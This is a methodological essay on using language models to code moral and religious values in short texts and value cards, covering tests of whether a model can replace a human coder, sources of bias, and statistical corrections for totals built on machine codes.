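One of Claude Sonnet 4's answers illustrates this kind of error. A Reddit comment condemned a therapist for breaking a confidence, and the model marked all five foundations. Its reason for sanctity was that the comment treats confidentiality as sacred. Skorski and Landowska present this as moral content that the human coders had missed, and an independent expert who checked disputed posts agreed with the models on most of them. But the comment contains nothing about God, the soul or purity, so a coder using Jensen's manual would have no grounds for coding it as divinity.

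Results for Schwartz's values are more mixed. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could name the main value in 1,000 short Russian texts. Across 20 model runs with reliable output, the models matched the reference label for 68% of the texts. The best model matched it for 86%, and individual people matched it 78% of the time. The texts may have been easier for models, because the researchers had selected ones on which two other models agreed. But the people had definitions of the values, while the models had only the names.

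For a moral graph, the direction of the errors matters as much as their number. The models found only 61% of the texts about Tradition (respect for inherited customs), although 91% of the texts they labeled Tradition belonged there. They mistook Tradition for Conformity in 13.7% of cases and made the opposite mistake in only 2.3%. When errors run mostly in one direction, few of them cancel out in a count, so the category that loses texts looks rarer than it is. If models similarly mistook divinity for community, a graph would seem to contain less religion and more social duty than it does.

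How well models code also depends on the length of the text and the task. On 4,503 social media posts, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports that a model's ratings were closer to the consensus than the average person's, with a typical error of 1.45 points compared with 1.74. The two-stage coder in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* reached a kappa of about .62 with people, while two people reached .75 on whether a value was present. On the Chinese interviews, the best model came close to the experts' level of agreement about which three values were most prominent, but not about their order. The experts' alpha was only .39, so this was a low standard.

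Models can also agree with people about a verdict and disagree about the reason. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, asked people and models to judge 500 short moral cases. The three leading models matched the majority of people on 88% to 89% of the verdicts. For cases of everyday wrongdoing, the participants and models also selected moral principles, such as harm or promise-keeping, to explain their verdicts. On a scale where 1 means identical selections, the average overlap was .42 between two people, .35 between a person and a model, and .69 between two leading models.

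The gap between .42 and .35 is small, so the models' reasons were not bizarre. But models chose respectfulness more often than people did, and promise-keeping less often. This points to a risk for the ground rule, because a model that has to guess why a line matters may supply the reason that models usually give. The study asked models to give their own reasons rather than classify someone else's, so it doesn't show how often this would happen with a codebook.

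### Deciding whether a model can replace a coder

Whether a kappa of .62 is good enough for a model depends on how well people do at the same task. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the model with each human coder in turn. The test needs at least three coders and 50 to 100 texts.

1. Leave out one coder.
2. For each text, check whether the model or the coder who was left out agrees with more of the remaining coders. A tie counts for both.
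3. Test whether the model does at least nearly as well as that coder across all the texts. The model gets a small allowance because it is cheaper, from 10 percentage points against crowd workers to 20 against experts.
4. Repeat this for every coder. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose that two people code a line as autonomy, a third codes it as community, and the model codes it as autonomy. When the third person is left out, the model agrees with both of the others and the third person agrees with neither, so the model wins. When either of the first two is left out, the model and that person each agree with one of the remaining two, so they tie.

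At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried, but results varied within datasets, with models passing on some aspects of a summary's quality and failing on others. A card project should therefore test models on each ethic separately.

The original test requires the same people to code all the texts. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. Their version repeatedly draws a random set of texts, takes three human codes for each, replaces one with the model's code, and compares the agreement before and after. A model passes if the replacement is very unlikely to increase disagreement by more than 10%. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35% of the combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 47% with the best prompt for each combination. The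 strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

The results also depended heavily on the task. Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasion or hate speech. On a dataset of moral judgments, human agreement was .38. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to .45, while a small open model lowered it to .10. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least .2, because in their simulations a model answering at random began to pass when agreement fell below .1.

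About 100 texts are often enough, but yes-or-no questions such as "Is this divinity?" need more. The American graph has fewer cards than that. Treating each line as a text would give a larger sample, but lines on the same card are not independent, so the random draws should select whole cards. The project would also need a third human coder.

In the simulations, a model that followed the larger of two groups of coders usually passed, even though it ignored the smaller group's view. This is another limitation that matters for religious content, because if two secular coders overlook divinity and one religious coder sees it, a model that also overlooks it will look like a good replacement. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group, which would take at least three coders from each background.

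### When the coder and the writer share habits

GPT-4 interviewed the participants and wrote the cards and stories. If models tend to describe values in terms of personal growth, an automatic coder may code such descriptions at face value. Human coders would be more likely to notice that the card about discipline gives no reason for instilling it.

*Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) provides some evidence for common habits. Wu and Piper collected 588 lessons that people from 14 language groups drew from the same 14 stories, and asked models for lessons too. Most models' lessons varied less across languages than people's did. The models' lessons also fitted Schwartz's ten values much more easily. GPT-4o coded the lessons and found none of these values in 35.9% of the people's lessons, but in only 2.6% of the models'. Wu and Piper had replaced about 12% of the human lessons because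 they looked machine-written, which may have widened the gap.

The cards may therefore seem easier to code than what participants said, and high agreement on the cards would partly reflect GPT-4's tidy wording. Rewriting can also weaken clues to a person's outlook. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), the correlation between people's concern for loyalty and their use of words about sanctity was .14 in their original texts and between .08 and .12 after models rephrased them, though these differences are small and uncertain.

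Using a model from another developer is a sensible first check, but it may not be enough. Machidon and colleagues tested leading models from three developers, and the models' reasons still overlapped far more than people's did. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people.

A stronger test would have people write cards from a sample of the interviews, alongside GPT-4's cards. Human coders, an OpenAI model and a model from another developer would code both sets without labels showing who wrote which. If only the OpenAI model found more autonomy on GPT-4's cards, it would probably share a tendency with GPT-4. If both models did but the human coders didn't, the tendency would be common to models more generally. If the human coders did too, GPT-4's cards would really contain more autonomy, and GPT-4 would have introduced it.

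This test requires the interviews. Without them, a person could reword the existing cards in plain language while keeping each reason. If a card's code changes after the rewording, the original code depended on GPT-4's style.

### Religious language

A model learns what religious language looks like from its training texts. If these discuss Christianity more than other religions, or describe other religions mainly from the outside, the model may recognise prayer and scripture as divinity but treat an offering to ancestors as a family custom. Models mistake Tradition for Conformity but not the reverse, which suggests how this could happen. In the texts that many models got wrong, Chetvergov and colleagues found that models often mistook inherited practice for obedience.

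There is little direct evidence on how religious framing affects coding. *Western, Religious or Spiritual* (2023) found that two versions of GPT-3.5 were more likely to call an immoral action moral if the prompt presented it as a "religious action". These models are old, and the task was to judge actions, not to classify reasons.

A project can test a language model for religious bias by changing only the tradition named in a statement. For example, "CHOICES that follow the Bible because God commands it" becomes "CHOICES that follow the Quran because God commands it". Both statements belong to divinity, so any consistent difference in their codes is an error.

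Swaps between less similar traditions need more care, because the correct code may change too. For example, a duty to a Hmong ancestor should get half a point each for community and divinity. The project should first ask people who know the tradition to code these lines, then check whether the model codes both ethics or only one. A model that always leaves out divinity would make religious traditions that centre on the family look secular.

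### Keywords and category names

Models can also code a text by a single word and overlook the codebook's definitions. One of the models that Halterman and Keith tested labelled a text as a rally because it contained the word "rally", although the event fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration. It also suggested a welfare category for a statement about education funding, despite a rule excluding education from that category. With value cards, a similar mistake would be to code the "Epistemic Humility" card as divinity because of the word "humility".

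Category names can cause the same problem. A model that uses the everyday meaning of "autonomy" would probably code the nurse who comforts a frightened patient under community.

Halterman and Keith tested for this by replacing the category names with neutral ones, such as "LABEL_1", and by attaching each name to another category's definition. Both changes made the coding worse, which showed that the models had relied on the names. With most of the codebook removed, one model did better with the names alone than with names and definitions. These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may follow definitions more closely, but the tests are easy to repeat. If a model codes comforting a friend as community under the original names, but as autonomy when the categories are called A, B and C, it had been using the everyday meaning of "autonomy".

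Another of their tests adds an arbitrary exception to the codebook, such as that a category doesn't apply if the text mentions an elephant. The researcher then adds a mention of an elephant to some texts. A model that follows the codebook should reject the category only when both the exception and the elephant are present. The models did poorly on this test too.

Two further checks are specific to cards. The first is to hide the title and the instruction from the model. Under the ground rule, three of the four lines on the "Religious Adherence" card are coded as having too little information, and that code should stay the same when the title is visible. If the model then codes them as divinity, it is coding the title rather than the lines.

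The second check uses pairs of lines that separate a keyword from its usual reason. "HUMILITY about the limits of one's evidence" and "OPENNESS about the limits of one's evidence" should get the same code, while "HUMILITY before God" and "HUMILITY before one's elders" should get different codes.

### Changes in the prompt

Some of the codes a language model assigns depend on how the researcher words the prompt. Kostina and colleagues tried four prompts on the same interviews, presented both whole and in segments. They measured how well each model agreed with itself across these eight versions. The most consistent model had an alpha of .55 and the least consistent .13. The order of the categories can also affect a model's codes, as it did for all four models in one of Halterman and Keith's tests.

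The choice of model can matter even more, especially when deciding whether any code applies to a text. GPT-4o found no Schwartz value in more than a third of Wu and Piper's human lessons, but Gemini 2.5 Flash found none in only 4.8% of them.

The researcher should write several reasonable versions of the prompt in advance, with the categories in different orders, and report how many codes change. The researcher should test the order of the lines on a card in the same way. The model is given two cards together only when it codes a story. It should code each story with the cards in both orders, because a code that depends on which card comes first is not evidence about the story.

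Choosing the prompt that produces the best agreement with the human codes and then reporting that agreement as the model's accuracy would be a form of kappa-hacking. The researcher can instead choose the prompt on practice cards and measure its agreement on different cards.

### Recognising the theory

A model may have learned about Shweder's theory, the criticism of Kohlberg and the claim that Americans favour autonomy. If the prompt mentions the three ethics and a vote about wisdom, the model could produce the result expected from this literature. It could also use a definition from memory instead of the codebook's.

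Models can work with such theories. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) asked eight models to rank the five moral foundations, and all eight put purity last. The models also placed most of their own reasoning in the two highest of Kohlberg's six stages and spread human reasoning across all six. These results suggest that a model asked which card is wiser might reproduce the ranking that the coding is supposed to investigate, though they don't show that models would code cards wrongly. The automatic coder's input should therefore never include that question or the direction of an arrow.

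Using neutral category names and leaving out Shweder's name also help here. To measure any remaining effect, the researcher can give the model three versions of the instructions: one that mentions no expectation, one that says the researcher expects a surplus of autonomy, and one that says the researcher expects a surplus of divinity. If the codes differ between versions, the model is sensitive to what the instructions say about the study, and even the first version may contain hints.

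### Where automatic coding is worthwhile

Automatic coders are most useful for comparing rules. Testing six versions of the code sheet on 340 lines, with five runs of each, would require 10,200 codes, which would take one person 170 hours at a minute per line. A model can also start each version afresh, whereas a person would remember the earlier ones. The results would show which cards' main ethic changes between versions and whether the surplus of moves towards autonomy depends on a particular rule.

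A model saves very little for a single coding of the small American graph, but it would save a lot for the thousands of texts in OpenAI's CoVal dataset or for a larger international graph. Fine-tuning (further training on texts that people have coded) could also become practical at that scale. Halterman and Keith raised one model's score on the Pakistani reports from .53 to .82 by fine-tuning it, but they had about 21,000 coded examples.

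A model can also help human coders find what they have missed. By the standard in *Beyond Human Judgment*, the average person missed 59% of the tweets that expressed sanctity. After two people have coded all the cards and calculated their agreement, the model can list the lines where it found a religious ground and they didn't. The coders reread these lines and decide whether the words support the model's reason. They should also reread the lines where they found divinity and the model didn't, because checking only the model's additions could only increase the divinity count.

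## Correcting results that rest on machine codes

Coding a moral graph produces totals, such as the share of cards under each ethic and the number of moves in each direction. A coder that is right about nine cards in ten can still get these totals badly wrong, because the error in the totals depends on which cards it miscodes.

### How errors change shares and directions

For a rare category like divinity, wrong marks distort the measured share more than missed cards do. In the earlier example of 1,000 lines, the model marked 162 as divinity when only 50 were, giving a share of 16% instead of 5%. If the model missed half of the real ones, the share would still be 14%, while halving its wrong marks would lower the share to 10%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same pattern for content that breaks a platform's rules.

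Directions are more complicated to correct. The table shows an invented graph of 80 upgrades in which every card belongs to autonomy or community and appears in only one upgrade. Forty upgrades cross between the two ethics, 32 stay within autonomy and 8 stay within community. The last column gives the average count each coder would produce.

| Coder | Cards coded correctly | Real moves (to autonomy, to community) | Counted moves |
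|---|---|---|---|
| Gets a random 20% of cards wrong | 80% | 30, 10 | 26, 14 |
| Mistakes half of all community cards for autonomy | 83% | 20, 20 | 12, 12 |
| Mistakes half of the winning community cards for autonomy | 91% | 20, 20 | 24, 10 |

The first coder's errors make a real shift in one direction look weaker. They hide some real moves and add false ones equally in both directions, which pulls the split towards even. If they changed a split of 30 to 10 into 26 to 14, the researcher would no longer call the result significant. By the sign test, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen by chance about 0.2% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

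The second coder overuses the autonomy code, raising autonomy's share of the cards from 65% to about 83%. But it miscodes winning and losing cards equally often, so the moves stay balanced.

The third coder does the most harm even though it is the most accurate. Because it miscodes only winning cards, it creates an apparent direction where none exists, and the result would be significant on a sign test (p of about 0.024). This can happen even if the coder has no access to the arrows. If participants prefer cards that mention personal growth, and the model treats those words as a sign of autonomy, it will miscode more winning community cards than losing ones.

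*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports a similar result from a simulated drug study with a true effect of 1.0. A coder with random errors and 85% accuracy reduced the estimated effect to 0.62. Two coders with about 94% accuracy, whose errors depended on whether the patient had taken the drug, produced estimates of 0.37 and 1.43.

### How often conclusions change in practice

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often machine codes change a study's conclusion. They repeated 37 coding tasks from social science with 18 language models and at least five prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong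 if only the model's labels or only the human labels showed a significant difference, or if the two differences pointed in opposite directions.

Conclusions were wrong about 31% of the time with the best models, about 50% with the smallest, and about 53% with random labels. Higher accuracy reduced the risk, but on one task conclusions were wrong 16% of the time even with an accuracy score of 96 out of 100. The risk was unrelated to how well people agreed on a task, and passing the test by Calderon and colleagues did not rule it out. A model can therefore be a good replacement for a human coder on individual cards and still get the direction of the arrows wrong.

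A researcher could nearly always get the result they wanted by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. This still happened for about 70% when only the seven best models were used. A card project should therefore choose its models and prompts in advance and report the count of moves under all of them.

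The 31% includes some trivial changes, because a result that moves from just below the 5% significance threshold to just above it counts as a wrong conclusion. The strongest model tested was GPT-4o. Current models far surpass it, but Baumann and colleagues found that the risk of a wrong conclusion fell more and more slowly as models grew.

Yang and Wang reanalysed two published studies and found larger changes. In a trial of reading lessons with 5,494 pupils, the lessons' estimated effect on the pupils' writing was 0.44 with human graders' scores and between 0.19 and 0.35 with scores from eight language models. The second study found that Russian state television mentioned officials more often in good economic news than in bad. This result reversed with codes from two of the eight models.

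Nakamura and colleagues object to treating every difference from a human code as a model error. They compared models with a third human coder on the seven of their 14 tasks where human coders agreed most. The models matched the third coder on about 89% of texts when the other two coders agreed, but on only 66% when the two disagreed. Ambiguous texts may therefore explain many of the differences between model and human codes. They are less likely to explain the findings of Baumann and colleagues, who removed texts on which the human coders disagreed.

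### The correction

The usual repair is to have people code a random sample of the cards and measure how far the model's figure is off. For a share, each card counts as 1 if the coder marks it as divinity and 0 if not:

**Corrected share = model's share among all cards + average of (human code − model code) in the sample**

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) calls the adjustment a "rectifier", and survey researchers call the method the difference estimator. The method requires no assumptions about why or how often the model is wrong.

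Suppose a model marks 40 of 1,000 cards (4%) as divinity, and people code a random 200 of them.

| | Model: divinity | Model: not divinity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: divinity | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| People: not divinity | 2 | 180 | 182 |
| Total | 8 | 192 | 200 |

People mark ten more cards than the model does, which is 5% of the sample, so the corrected share is 4% + 5% = 9%.

The correction is uncertain because it comes from only 200 cards. The difference between the codes is 1 for 12 cards, −1 for 2 cards and 0 for the rest, which gives a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. The human codes alone also give a share of 9% (18 out of 200), with a standard error of 2.0 points. People could reduce that error to 1.8 points without the model by coding about 43 more cards, so at a minute per card this model saves less than an hour of work. If it had missed only two of the 18 cards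 and wrongly marked two others, the standard error would be 1.0 point, the same as with about 820 human-coded cards.

These figures are for the correction alone. If the 1,000 cards are a sample from a larger collection, the model's 4% is uncertain too, and the total standard error rises to about 1.9 points. If the goal is to describe only these 1,000 cards, both standard errors fall by about a tenth, because people have already coded a fifth of the cards.

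A poor model can make the corrected figure worse than the human codes alone. The model that marked 162 lines instead of 50 would raise the standard error from 1.5 to 2.3 points in a sample of 200. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the model's codes a weight:

**Corrected share = human share in the sample + weight × (model's share among all cards − model's share in the sample)**

A weight of 1 gives the first formula, and a weight of 0 leaves out the model's codes. The best weight depends on how closely the model's codes follow the human ones. For the model with 162 marks, the best weight is about 0.28, which lowers the standard error to 1.4 points, slightly less than with the human codes alone.

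*PPI++* presents this weighting as essentially never worse than using human codes alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this holds only for large samples, because the researcher has to estimate the weight from the same few human codes. For normally distributed data, the weighting improves on human codes alone only if the correlation between the human and machine codes exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human codes. This threshold is .07 for 200 human codes and .26 for 17. The threshold for yes-or-no codes is more complicated, but small samples cause the same problem.

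A project can also correct all five ground codes together by recording how people recode each machine label. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) did this for UK police logs, using human reviews of 250 of 3,850 segments. The correction reduced the "Uncertain" category from 17.3% to 5.7%, but the margins of error for rare categories remained wide. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that a related method needs enough human-coded examples of every category, and suggests merging rare ones. Merging divinity with another ethic would defeat the purpose of coding a moral graph, so correcting one ethic at a time is safer.

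### Correcting a direction

The same method works for arrows if people code both cards of each upgrade in a random sample. An upgrade scores 1 if it moves from community to autonomy, −1 if it moves the other way, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model finds 500 moves towards autonomy and 300 towards community among 2,000 upgrades, a surplus of 10%. In a random sample of 200, the human score is 1 lower than the model's for 26 upgrades and 1 higher for 14. The average difference is −6 percentage points, so the corrected surplus is 4%. Its standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the true surplus could easily be zero.

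That margin covers only the uncertainty from having people code 200 of the upgrades rather than all of them. The researcher still has to allow for popular cards that appear in many upgrades.

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) extends the correction to comparisons between groups, using a method called design-based supervised learning. A statistical model first predicts the human code of every text from the machine code and other information, such as the question a card answers. For each text people have coded, the method then adds the prediction error to the prediction, after dividing the error by the text's chance of being in the sample. If people code one card in five, each error counts five times, because it also stands for cards that nobody checked. A card project could use this method to test whether moves towards autonomy are more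 common for one question than for another.

The correction removes bias. On 500 texts that a model had coded for misinformation with 78% accuracy, the model's estimate of the share with misinformation was off by 9 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval almost never contained the true value. After correction with 100 human codes, the estimate was right on average and its interval contained the true value 96% of the time. Its typical error was 4.3 points, only slightly smaller than the 5.0 points from using the 100 human codes alone.

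In other tests, the gain over human codes was also modest or uncertain. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared two corrections on four datasets. Both beat human codes alone on average, but design-based supervised learning did worse than human codes on one dataset, and both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 human codes. Baumann and colleagues found that corrections greatly reduced false differences but missed many more real ones. On average, 1,000 human codes alone led to fewer wrong conclusions than any combination with a model.

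### What the correction assumes

The sample must be random, or at least give every card a known, nonzero chance of selection. The lines that coders reread because the model's codes differed from theirs do not qualify, since they contain far more errors than usual. The researcher must also have chosen the prompt using separate practice cards.

The correction also treats the human codes as correct. If people overlook half of the divinity cards, the correction will move the model's figure towards their undercount. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, propose a second correction for this. Two people code the sample, and an expert or panel decides the correct codes for a random part of it. These decisions are used to correct the two coders' codes, which are then used to correct the model's. In tests where the coders' codes were noisy but still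 informative, this reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using only the expert or panel decisions.

The panel can review mostly cards on which the coders disagree, but it must also review some on which they agree. Otherwise, nobody would notice a religious reason that two secular coders had both missed. The corrected figure estimates what the panel would decide if it reviewed every card, so if the panel missed the same reasons, the error would remain.

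For cards with more than one reasonable code, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range. If 60 of 1,000 cards clearly express divinity and another 50 might, the share is between 6% and 11%. To avoid reading every card, a researcher can have several models code them all and label a card as possibly ambiguous when the models disagree. People then check a random sample of these labels, and the researcher corrects the labels in the same way as the codes.

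The correction adjusts totals but leaves the code of each card unchanged, so it can't show which upgrades the model misread. It also can't restore a reason that is missing from a card. If a participant spoke about the soul and GPT-4 left it out, the human coder and the model will probably both code the card without divinity. Their codes then don't differ, so the correction can't account for the omission.

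### When to code everything by hand

For the American graph of 85 cards, hand coding is simpler and better. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends that experts code 5–10% of a collection to correct a model, here only four to nine cards. Even if experts coded 17 cards and the model were as good as the one in the first example, a corrected divinity share of 9% would have a standard error of nearly 6 points. If two people code the whole graph, there is no sampling error and every upgrade has a human code. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) also notes that manual coding can be cheaper for small projects, because preparing and testing a model takes time.

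Coding all of the roughly 15,000 rubric items in the CoVal dataset would take one person 250 hours at a minute each, while coding a random 500 would take a little over eight hours. If 9% of the items expressed divinity, those 500 codes would estimate that share with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Adding codes from the better of the two models in the first example would halve the error, while adding codes from the poorer one would reduce it only to about 1.2 points.

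A project can find out which kind of model it has by having people code a small random pilot sample. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of human codes needed to detect an effect of a given size. If the model's codes are uninformative, that number is the same as it would be in a study without a model.
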